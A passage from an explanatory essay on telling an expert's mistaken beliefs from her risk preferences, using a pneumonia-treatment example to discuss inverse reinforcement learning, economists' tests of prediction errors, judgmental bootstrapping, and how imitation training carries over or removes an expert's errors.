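Treating fewer patients leaves 40 people with pneumonia untreated and spares 760 healthy people a useless drug. That is a gain of 400 units by the mistaken doctor's own standards but a loss of 200 by the cautious doctor's. If the hospital took the cautious doctor's preference for an error, it would cause that loss while believing it was fixing a mistake. If it took the mistaken doctor's error for caution, it would keep treating everyone and miss the gain of 400 units.

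A developer can make that second misreading without noticing. Suppose he gives the model accurate probabilities and then infers the threshold from the doctor's records. She treated patients whose real risk was 5%, so he concludes that her threshold is below 5%. The system then treats everyone, as she did, even though its probabilities are accurate.

Records of more varied patients would be of limited help in telling a mistaken belief from a preference about risk. Suppose they show that the doctor stops treating when the real risk falls below about 2.4%. An accurate doctor would do this if she thought the benefit was about 40 times the harm. The mistaken doctor would do it if she thought the benefit was 9 times the harm, because the straight line that describes her errors in log-odds puts her stated risk at 10% when the real risk is 2.4%. Any error that raises all of a doctor's probabilities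 but keeps the patients in the same order has the same effect on her decisions as a lower threshold.

Even a faithful copy, which only has to repeat what the doctor did, has this problem, because it will eventually face new conditions. If resistance spreads and the harm of an unnecessary treatment doubles, the mistaken doctor's threshold rises to 2/11, or 18%, and the cautious doctor's to 2/26, or 8%. The mistaken doctor still treats everyone, because she believes the lower-risk patients have a 20% chance, while the cautious doctor stops treating those patients. The developer can't tell from the old records which of these a copy should do.

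Economists try to infer preferences for the same reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, whose tax on new cars had long been among the highest in the world and had changed little. Past data could not show how buyers would respond to a much lower tax, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated buyers' preferences for cars and used them to calculate the response.

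### Why more observations do not settle it

Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning term for inferring what people want from what they do. It usually produces a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how good it is for the person. Behaviour cloning needs no reward function, because it copies the actions directly. Rawat and Rust compare inverse reinforcement learning with the methods economists use for the same purpose, and find that researchers in both fields struggle because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

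A larger sample does not remove this difficulty. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour also produce the same records, so no statistical method can distinguish them. Part of the ambiguity is harmless. Someone who watches a perfectly accurate doctor prescribe can learn how much better she thinks it is to treat a sick patient than not to treat one, but not how bad she thinks pneumonia is in itself. The observer does not need to know that to prescribe as she would.

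The ambiguity becomes much worse when the person may also be making mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes a person as a combination of a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's reasoning, false beliefs and biases. An observer knows the behaviour, π, and wants to find R.

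Mindermann and Armstrong prove that a person's policy π is compatible with every reward function R. For any R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. Their proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help. They also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that whatever a system does in this state of ignorance, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss.

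Mindermann and Armstrong argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest. The pneumonia doctor might want nothing and prescribe by reflex. She might want only to do exactly what she does, and succeed every time. Or she might hate doing exactly what she does and always choose the option she likes least. Each of these takes hardly any more code than a description of her behaviour.

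Worse, we can take any sensible explanation of an expert's behavior and reverse both the goal and the skill it assumes. A doctor who tries to help her patients and mostly succeeds becomes one who tries to harm them and mostly fails. The reversed explanation predicts the same prescriptions and is about as simple.

A sensible explanation must also specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, which takes extra information. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this last step but do not prove it, and their results about simplicity hold only for programming languages that are "reasonable" in a sense nobody has defined exactly. They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when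 someone else is being irrational.

A hospital can easily assume that its doctor means well and is fairly competent. This rules out the most bizarre explanations of her decisions, such as that she is trying to harm her patients and failing. But it does not distinguish a mistaken doctor from a cautious one, because both can mean well and be fairly competent.

In the post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a developer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. He thinks even this developer would not know how to work out a reasonable approximation of what the person wants.

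His reason is that developers normally choose between models by how well they predict, and a model that predicts a person perfectly can only imitate that person. To do better than the expert, a system needs a model of her mistakes, because that model determines which parts of her behaviour it should drop. Better prediction does not provide this model, because "she believes 20% and has a threshold of 10%" and "she knows it is 5% and has a threshold of 4%" both predict that she will treat all 1,000 patients.

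Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about error work well enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. Rawat and Rust describe one example, in which Google Maps used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Christiano doubts that the approach will extend to designing a city or running a company. Prescribing antibiotics is narrower than either, but unlike a driver choosing a route, a doctor may never find out that she was wrong, so her errors may not average out.

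### Learning the mistakes as well as the preferences

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a model of human error from data. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that treats people as rational apart from random slips cannot tell whether she wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. If it assumes the wrong bias, it may infer that she enjoys writing through the night.

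Shah and colleagues knew that the impossibility result made assumptions necessary, so they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks.

When an observer knows a person's goal in a task, only the person's errors are left to explain. In chess, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so an observer can attribute a blunder to bad judgment rather than a desire to lose. Shah and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict a person's behaviour in tasks with known goals. They then held the network fixed and searched for the goals that best explained the person's behaviour in other tasks.

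The study's subjects were simulated agents that moved around a grid with good and bad squares and sometimes slipped sideways. An overconfident agent overestimated the chance of the most likely result of each move, so it took the shortest route to its goal, right past a large bad area. An underconfident agent took a long detour to avoid a danger it would probably never have met. Someone who assumed that this agent's beliefs were accurate would conclude that it had an extreme dread of the bad squares. A hospital that reasoned the same way would mistake a doctor's overestimate of risk for caution.

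Learning the errors could lead to better estimates of the goals than assuming the wrong kind of error. But the neural network was a less accurate planner than the exact calculation it replaced, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the errors. Shah and colleagues recommended combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases. Neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so the loss from using one may be smaller today, but assumptions are still necessary.

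The assumption that a person errs in the same way across tasks is also doubtful. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption because people may have rules of thumb for particular domains. In Li's experiments, people who overestimated their performance on one task did not reliably do so on others. A hospital that wants to learn how its doctor misjudges pneumonia should therefore use cases of suspected pneumonia.

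*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the middle way in studying decisions that language models make in repeated games. The researchers list in advance the ways a choice may depart from the best one: imprecision, a tendency to repeat earlier actions, planning only one step ahead, and occasional lapses. They calculate how probable the observed choices would be under each combination of preferences and errors, then use Bayesian inference to weigh each combination by that probability and by how plausible it was to begin with.

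When several combinations of beliefs and preferences fit the data about equally well, this method gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single, falsely precise one. For the pneumonia doctor, the range would include both a 10% threshold, if her beliefs are inflated, and a 4% threshold, if they are accurate. But the method considers only the errors on the researchers' list, and it assumes particular rules for the game and a particular strategy for the other player. If the list for a doctor left out overestimation of risk, the analysis would attribute all of her overtreatment to caution.

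*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) examines a related danger, that the learning system wrongly estimates the likely situation in which someone expressed a preference. The paper derives a limit on how far this error can distort the inferred reward function. This distortion adds to ordinary sampling error, so a developer who reports only the sampling error will be too sure of the expert's preferences.

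### What economists can learn from decisions alone

Economists often have records of decisions and outcomes but no access to the people who decided. Under certain assumptions, they can still show that some decisions cannot be a matter of preference.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) studied judges in New York City who decided between 2008 and 2013 whether to release defendants before trial. The judges had to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released. A judge who releases few people may be overestimating that risk, or she may think a missed hearing is much worse than an unnecessary detention.

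Rambachan's test checks whether a judge releases riskier defendants than those she detains. Suppose she predicts accurately and detains everyone whose risk exceeds her threshold. The threshold may vary with some characteristics, such as race, because she may be harsher toward some groups. Among defendants who share those characteristics, no group she releases should fail to appear more often than a group she detains would have if released. If one does, no threshold can explain her decisions, and she must be making mistakes in prediction.

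Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved, so Rambachan calculates the highest failure rate they could have had. The city assigns cases to judges roughly at random, so different judges see similar defendants. The defendants a lenient judge releases therefore provide information about the ones a strict judge detains. A judge fails the test only if some group she released had a higher failure rate than the highest one possible for a group she detained.

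A hospital could do the same with a doctor who treats only some of her patients. Suppose 12% of the fast-breathing patients she leaves untreated have pneumonia, while at most 6% of the normally breathing patients she treats could have had it. If breathing rate does not change the benefit or harm of antibiotics, no risk threshold can justify treating the second group but not the first.

At least 20% of the judges failed, and the figure is the same in the version Rambachan published in 2024. These judges' beliefs responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. Rambachan then estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced their decisions. He measured success by combining the detention rate with the rate at which released defendants failed to appear, and he assumed the worst about anything the data didn't show. Using the algorithm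 only at the extremes of risk, where the mistakes occurred, improved the result by up to 20%. Using it for all their decisions could make the result up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight each kind of harm received. These results favour correcting an expert only where there is evidence of a mistake.

The test needs two assumptions, and Rambachan proves that it cannot detect any mistakes without them. The first is that some characteristics affect the judge's prediction but not her preferences. Rambachan assumes, for example, that a record of earlier misconduct before trial matters to her only as a sign of risk. If every characteristic could also affect her preferences, she could have a different threshold for each kind of defendant, and those thresholds could explain any pattern of decisions. The second is a limit on how the detained defendants could have behaved if released. Without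 that limit, the test could not rule out that she learned in the courtroom exactly who would fail to appear.

Even with both assumptions, the test would not detect the pneumonia doctor's mistaken beliefs. She treats everyone, so there are no untreated patients for comparison. If she did leave some untreated, they would be the ones at lowest risk, because she ranks patients well. Her probabilities are too high for every patient, and her decisions look like those of an accurate doctor with a low threshold for treatment.

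Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), studied radiologists who looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays at American veterans' hospitals. Some diagnosed it much more often than others, although the hospitals assigned patients to them more or less at random. Those who diagnosed it more often also tended to miss more cases, which suggests that they were worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia, those who diagnosed it more often should have missed fewer cases.

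The economists then estimated skill and preferences together. Differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in the radiologists' decisions. The estimates also suggest that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, which makes it sensible for a less skilled radiologist to diagnose pneumonia more readily. A high rate of diagnosis can therefore result from difficulty telling which patients have pneumonia, as well as from overestimating its probability or fearing missed cases.

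To get these estimates, the economists had to assume a particular mathematical form for the information radiologists get from an X-ray, and that radiologists choose the best threshold for their own level of skill. A radiologist who overestimates how common pneumonia is would break the second assumption, and her mistake would appear in the analysis as an especially strong dread of missing a case. The study is good evidence that skill and preferences both matter, but a hospital cannot use it to determine whether one doctor's probabilities are too high.

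Mullainathan and Obermeyer, in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), examined how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk from information available at the time, then compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. The doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test. They also failed to test many patients whose risk was predictably high, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died.

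A doctor who dreads missing a heart attack might test too many people, and one who wants to save money might test too few. Neither preference explains why the same doctors did both. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that the doctors misjudged the risk, partly because they gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

An untested patient might have looked healthier in person than in the records, so the algorithm could have misjudged a patient whom the doctor judged correctly. The economists checked this by tracking untested patients' outcomes and by comparing shifts when doctors happened to test more people with shifts when they tested fewer. These checks make it much harder to argue that the doctors knew better than the algorithm.

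Rambachan notes that studies of medical testing and diagnosis, including both of these, assume that the stakes are the same for every patient, so that a patient's characteristics affect only how likely the doctor thinks the illness is. This assumption is often questionable, because a doctor may decide against testing a frail, high-risk patient if the treatment that would follow is too dangerous. If there are many such patients, some apparent mistakes are reasonable decisions. A hospital that has access to the doctor can ask her about these decisions.

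### Asking the expert for two numbers

The treatment records combine the doctor's estimate of the probability of pneumonia with the probability at which she would treat it, but the hospital can ask her for each separately. For each patient, she writes down the probability of pneumonia before she decides what to do. On another occasion, she answers questions that give her the probability, such as "If 50 of 1,000 patients like this one have pneumonia, would you treat them all?"

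If the doctor accepts the stated figure, her own estimate of the risk no longer affects her answer. The mistaken doctor, whose threshold is 10%, will say no, and the cautious doctor, whose threshold is 4%, will say yes. The hospital can narrow down a doctor's threshold by varying the figure. If she would not treat when 80 in 1,000 are ill but would when 150 are, her threshold is between 8% and 15%.

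Her written probabilities alone would not have been enough. Suppose she writes 20% for the 800 patients, believes that figure, and treats them all. Then her threshold is below 20%, but it could be 10% or 4%. If it is 10%, a system with the correct probability of 5% should stop treating these patients, but if it is 4%, the system should continue.

The doctor's written figure may also include a safety margin. If she thinks the risk is 5% but wants to be safe, she may write 20% so that nobody questions the prescription. The hospital can make this less likely by collecting her probabilities on a form that isn't used in treatment and grading them with a Brier score. Any departure from the true probability worsens the expected score, so her best strategy is to write what she believes. The form is also a practical way to create the task with a known goal that Shah and colleagues needed. If her figures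 for similar patients fall from 20% to 5% on the new form, the earlier ones included a safety margin. If they stay at 20%, she probably believes them.

The threshold can also reflect mistaken beliefs, because it depends on the ratio of benefit to harm, which is partly a medical question. A doctor may have a threshold of 4% because she cares a lot about missed cases, or because she thinks antibiotics save more lives than they do. The hospital should ask her what she expects treatment to achieve and compare her answer with the results of clinical trials. Her risk attitude is only what remains after the hospital corrects such errors. Whether the system should then act on her attitude, the hospital's or the patient's is a separate question.

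A developer who has both a doctor's probability estimate and her treatment threshold can check whether they predict her decisions. A doctor who writes 20% and has a threshold of 10% should treat. If she regularly leaves such patients untreated, one of the numbers is wrong or something else is affecting her decisions. The developer should also store the probability and the threshold as separate parts of the system, so that the probability can be corrected without changing the threshold.

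Asking her does not avoid the impossibility result, because her answers are also behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that even the order of the questions can change people's judgments of their own values. The hospital has to assume that she answers sincerely and that her answers about hypothetical patients resemble her decisions about real ones. But these assumptions are weaker than the assumption that all of her beliefs are accurate, and the hospital can test them in part by repeating questions in a different order.

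It can also tell her that only 5% of the patients she puts at 20% turn out to have pneumonia, and see whether she changes her prescriptions. She should stop treating these patients if she was mistaken about their risk, and carry on if she is just cautious. But people do not always absorb new information properly. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of what they already knew. So if the pneumonia doctor goes on treating everyone after hearing the 5% figure, she may have a very low threshold, or she may not have taken the figure in. The hospital should ask her for a new probability along with each new decision.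 If she still writes 20%, her prescriptions do not yet show whether she would treat at 5%.

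## What imitation training does to an expert's errors

Suppose the hospital has collected the pneumonia doctor's written probabilities for thousands of patients and trains a model to reproduce them. Her random errors tend to average out, because the model learns what she usually says about a certain kind of patient, but her overestimate of risk remains because she makes it with every patient. Training can also add errors she never made, for example if the model learns from her yes-or-no diagnoses instead of her probabilities, or lacks some of the information she had.

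### A regression model of a judge

Psychologists built simple imitators of experts decades before language models existed, using a method called judgmental bootstrapping (unrelated to bootstrapping in statistics). An analyst collects a judge's ratings of many cases and the facts the judge had about each one, then fits a linear regression, the weighted sum of those facts that comes closest to the ratings. The analyst then uses the regression in place of the judge. As in behaviour cloning, no information about outcomes goes into the model.

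*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with regression models of their own ratings. The psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation between the ratings and the patients' actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. For 86% of the psychologists, the model was more accurate. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

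The lens model equation, which psychologists developed in the 1960s, explains how a copy can be more accurate than the original:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

| Term | Meaning | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Accuracy of the judge | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| G | Match between the judge's weighted sum and the best one for predicting the outcome | 0.68 | 0.72 |
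| Re | How well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rs | How well a weighted sum predicts the judge's own ratings | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | Match between the parts of the ratings and the outcome that weighted sums miss | 0.08 | 0.13 |

A regression model applies its weights the same way every time, so its Rs is 1. The second half of the equation is therefore zero, and the model's accuracy is G × Re. For the typical psychologist, this is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Perfect consistency adds about 0.072 to the psychologist's accuracy, but the model loses about 0.046 because the psychologist has some useful insight that a weighted sum cannot express. The net gain is about 0.03.

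Goldberg also averaged the 29 ratings of each patient and built a model of this average. The averaged ratings scored 0.35 and their model scored 0.33. The higher Rs indicates that averaging had already removed much of the random variation, so the model had little to gain from consistency and still lost the extra insight.

The model of a judge keeps the judge's mistaken weights, because G is the same for both. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about certain information, a simulation of them will misuse that information too. An actuarial formula, which adds three of the questionnaire scores and subtracts two others, scored 0.44. Imitation therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between the typical psychologist and a good formula.

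### Random weights do about as well

Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, wrote in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that he had been wrong to believe that such models work by extracting the valid principles that an expert follows inconsistently. For each task, an assistant had generated 10,000 models with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each fact counted. For example, a higher test score always raised a student's predicted grades, but by a random amount.

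The table gives the average correlations with the outcome in five studies, from Dawes's later review in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's study) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
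| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights beat the model of the judge in three tasks, and equal weights beat it in all five. This is because weighted sums of the same facts usually give similar predictions if every fact counts in the right direction. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

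Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In a study by Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival. An AI trained to imitate the overall ratings would have been of little use for predicting survival. A hospital should therefore record what its doctor notices about each patient as well as her probability estimate.

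### How much a copy gains over an expert

Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) combined results from 259 tasks. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of models of those judges was 0.64. The models' advantage was largest when outcomes were predictable and judges were inconsistent. It was smaller when judges were experienced or had to find the relevant information themselves, as a doctor does when examining a patient. The journal version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

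Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task. Across 52 tasks, the models outperformed the judges by 0.07 on average, by 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts. In 14 medical tasks, the gain was zero. When the researchers corrected a subset of the data for measurement error and similar problems, the overall gain rose to 0.23 and the medical gain to 0.35. Because the medical estimate depends heavily on this correction, a hospital should not count on a copy sorting patients better than an experienced doctor.

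The method is most attractive when there are no outcomes to learn from. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* argues that it improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can use it blindly when outcome data are missing or vague. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea by combining expert judgment with a predictive model from another domain to generate training data.

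A model of an expert can still be less accurate than the expert if it uses the wrong kind of regression. Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers used financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the models that imitated them were right 72% of the time. But the models used weighted sums, which work badly with very lopsided distributions, and some of the ratios had such distributions. After Goldberg rescaled those ratios, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they imitated.

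### Why a better correlation can hide the same miscalibration

These studies measure accuracy by correlation, which does not measure calibration. If a doctor halved every probability she gave, the correlation with the outcomes would not change. Goldberg points out that a psychologist's assumptions about how common psychosis is could not affect the results. A mistaken assumption about how common pneumonia is could account for much of the pneumonia doctor's error, but studies like these would not detect it.

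An ordinary regression with a constant term, fitted to the expert's probabilities, also preserves their average. The model will therefore predict 340 cases of pneumonia among her 1,000 patients, as she does, when only 160 are ill, and collecting more of her judgments cannot correct this overestimate.

Imitation training affects random slips differently. The expert in the earlier example has well-calibrated private confidence, 60% for hard questions and 80% for easy ones, but she writes the wrong one of these numbers a quarter of the time. For each kind of question, one imitator gives the average of the numbers she writes, and another gives the number she writes most often.

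| | Hard questions (60% right) | Easy questions (80% right) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert, with slips | 60%, sometimes 80% | 80%, sometimes 60% | 0.2100 |
| Imitator of her average answer | 65% | 75% | 0.2025 |
| Imitator of her most common answer | 60% | 80% | 0.2000 |

Both imitators do better than the expert. Her slips still affect the average, pulling the two figures closer together, while the most common answer matches her private confidence exactly. But if her private confidence were ten points too high on every question, both imitators would reproduce that error.

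### Chess models that outplay their training data

A setting called temperature can make a language model favour the most common answer. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, or in chess to each possible next move, and then usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. A lower temperature, τ, raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With two options at 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.1 turns the 60% into about 98%. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable option.

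In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when a model can outperform every expert whose decisions it learned from. Their theory assumes unlimited training data in which each expert is equally likely to have labelled any given case. The trained model's probabilities then equal the average of the experts' probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model cannot beat the best expert at a temperature of 1, because its expected performance is the average of the experts' performances. They also prove that the model can beat the best expert at a sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most probable answer.

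This can happen even with a single expert. Suppose a chess player faces four possible moves, only one of them good. She deliberately plays the good move 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random, so overall she plays the good move 70% of the time and each bad move 10% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and always picks the most common move is right every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperatures help with any expert of this kind. They prove the same for groups in which each expert is perfect in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two of the areas.

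To test the theory, they trained models on transcripts of chess games from Lichess. Each model learned only from players below a certain rating and was not given the rules or shown the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

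Low temperatures helped most in a few positions where a weak player might blunder. For the model trained on the weakest players, the average chance of winning, as estimated by a chess engine, rose only from 37.8% to just under 40%, but the gain exceeded 5 percentage points in some positions. The model chose the engine's best move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a player rated 2,000 who makes random mistakes. Stronger players may therefore share more of their errors. The data fit this explanation, since players' choices in common positions varied less in the datasets that included stronger players. But the researchers did not test it by changing the variety of moves while holding skill constant.

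### Errors that experts share

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for a model to outperform the experts it imitates. In "skill denoising", the experts make unrelated errors, and their most common answer is right. In "skill selection", the experts know different subjects and say more about the ones they know. In "skill generalization", the model combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer.

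They tested these with invented experts who wrote about fictional people and places. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong independently, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. The wrong answers were scattered, so the right one was usually the most common. In reality, people who do not know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so the most common answer can be wrong. Skill selection can still work then, but only if the people who know the subject write about it more than those who don't.

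The model had more difficulty with questions that required combining facts from two experts. It reached 34% accuracy, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations occurred together. Its accuracy passed 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

A hospital whose model imitates only the pneumonia doctor has no other experts to select from or combine, so it can at best remove her random slips. Her most common answer for patients like the 200 is 90%, so a low temperature makes the model give 90% more consistently.

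Training on more doctors' answers would not necessarily help. Most practitioners in the survey overestimated the smoker's chance of pneumonia, so a model that learned their typical answer would have overestimated it too.

### Training on diagnoses instead of probabilities

Doctors often record a diagnosis without a numerical probability, so a developer may have only yes-or-no verdicts to train on. Suppose the pneumonia doctor writes "pneumonia" whenever she thinks it more likely than not. She would write it for all 200 patients to whom she would have given a 90% probability, and "no pneumonia" for the other 800.

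A model that learns from these records estimates the probability that she would write "pneumonia". For patients like the 200, that probability is close to 100%, because she has always written "pneumonia" for such patients. The model is well calibrated as a predictor of her verdicts. But if the hospital reads the model's output as the chance of disease, it will see a chance close to 100% for patients of whom only 60% are ill, and almost zero for patients of whom 5% are ill.

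| | For the 200 | For the 800 | Cases expected | Average confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's probabilities | 90% | 20% | 340 | 82% | 0.122 |
| Model of her verdicts | about 100% | about 0% | 200 | about 100% | 0.120 |
| True frequencies | 60% | 5% | 160 | 88% | 0.086 |

The model's favoured answer is right for 88% of the patients, and so is the expert's. Relative to that accuracy, she is slightly underconfident and the model is overconfident by 12 percentage points. But the model overestimates risk less, predicting 40 more cases than occur, while she predicts 180 more. Their Brier scores are almost the same because the improvement for the 800 patients offsets the damage for the 200. A developer who compared only the Brier scores would not notice that one kind of error had replaced another.

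The effect on patients depends on the risk threshold for treatment. At 10%, using the model of her verdicts means treating only the 200, which happens to be the better policy, while using an exact copy of her probabilities means treating everyone. At 4%, the 800 should be treated too, but the model of her verdicts puts their risk near zero, so 40 ill patients go untreated.

Low temperatures can do similar damage. They are useful for choosing a chess move, since a player can make only one. But if a model correctly gives pneumonia a 60% probability and a hospital estimates the risk by counting how often the model gives that diagnosis, a temperature of 0.1 will turn the 60% into 98%. The hospital should read the probability before the model applies a low temperature.

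### What the expert saw and the model did not

An imitator can also express confidence that only the expert's information would justify. Suppose two patients have identical charts, with the same age, fever and cough. The doctor listens to their lungs, hears crackling only in the first patient's, and writes 90% for the first and 20% for the second, but nobody records the sounds.

During training, the model receives the same chart with two different answers. It cannot learn when each answer is appropriate, so it learns how often each one occurs. If h stands for what the doctor heard, the model learns:

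P(answer | chart) = Σ P(answer | chart, h) × P(h | chart)

The sum runs over everything she might have heard. Drawing an answer from the left-hand side is equivalent to drawing an h at random and then answering as she would after hearing it. In effect, the model makes up an examination result and relies on it. If it also writes reports, it may describe crackling that nobody heard.

The damage is greatest if all 1,000 charts look the same and the doctor sorts her patients entirely by the sound of their lungs. A model that samples from her answers gives 90% to a random fifth of the patients and 20% to the rest. Only 16% of the patients it puts at 90% have pneumonia, compared with 60% of the patients she puts at 90%.

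| Who gives the probability | Probabilities given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor, who heard the lungs | 90% for 200, 20% for 800 | 0.122 |
| Model that draws one of her answers | 90% for a random 200, 20% for the rest | 0.245 |
| Model that gives her average answer | 34% for everyone | 0.167 |
| Model that gives her most common answer | 20% for everyone | 0.136 |
| The true rate | 16% for everyone | 0.134 |

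Sampling from the doctor's possible answers doubles her Brier score and is much worse than giving every patient the same 16%. The two models that always give the same figure don't make false distinctions between patients, but both still overestimate the risk. A regression predicts the average answer, so its predictions vary less when information is missing. A language model that samples from the doctor's possible answers instead varies its predictions as if it had the missing information.

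The same problem affects decisions about whether to look for more information. The doctor may order an X-ray only when the sound of the lungs leaves her in doubt. A model that imitates her orders X-rays at the same rate, even though it has not heard them and should be in doubt much more often. A gap in ability causes the same problem. If she calculates doses reliably in her head and rarely uses a calculator, a model that is worse at arithmetic will also learn to use one rarely.

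The opposite error is also possible. If the model can see records from other hospitals that the expert could not, it may ask the patient questions whose answers it already has, and then judge as if it had never seen those records. This is usually less dangerous, but it wastes time and makes the model look less capable than it is.

A developer can easily miss these errors because the AI's answers look like the doctor's and occur as often as hers do. Training on more charts of the same kind will not help, since an AI that imitates her successfully will still draw 90% as its answer a fifth of the time. Adding what the doctor heard to the charts would help, but the hospital would have to think of everything she perceives, including how ill a patient looks.

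The research on regression models mostly avoids this problem. Goldberg's psychologists and their models had the same 11 scores, and Dawes notes that comparisons between judges and statistical models leave out anything that only the judge could observe. But Karelaia and Hogarth found that the term C averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices, which may mean that experts use facts the researchers did not record, or combine the recorded ones in more complicated ways.

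### Whether a capable student inherits its teacher's confidence

A modern language model is trained on a great deal of medical text before it is trained on the doctor's judgments, and the earlier training might counteract her errors. AI researchers study a similar situation, called weak-to-strong generalization, in which a capable model learns from a weaker teacher's imperfect labels and still outperforms the teacher.

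Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse simple mathematical models of how a student can outperform the teacher it imitates. A penalty on large weights keeps a model from fitting chance patterns too closely. If the teacher's penalty was too weak, a student with a suitable penalty can correct some of the resulting error. A student can also do better than its teacher if its penalty better fits the structure of the problem. Finally, the student can learn the easy parts of a task from the teacher and rely on its own earlier training for the parts the teacher cannot learn.

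These mechanisms could help a model sort patients better than the doctor does, but they do not guarantee good calibration. Suppose that a model starts by putting patients like the 800 at the correct 5%, and that its earlier knowledge counts for as much as 100 of her judgments. It will put them at 12.5% after training on 100 judgments of 20%, and at 18.5% after training on 900. Training on more of her judgments removes more of the random noise, but it also brings the model closer to her overestimate.

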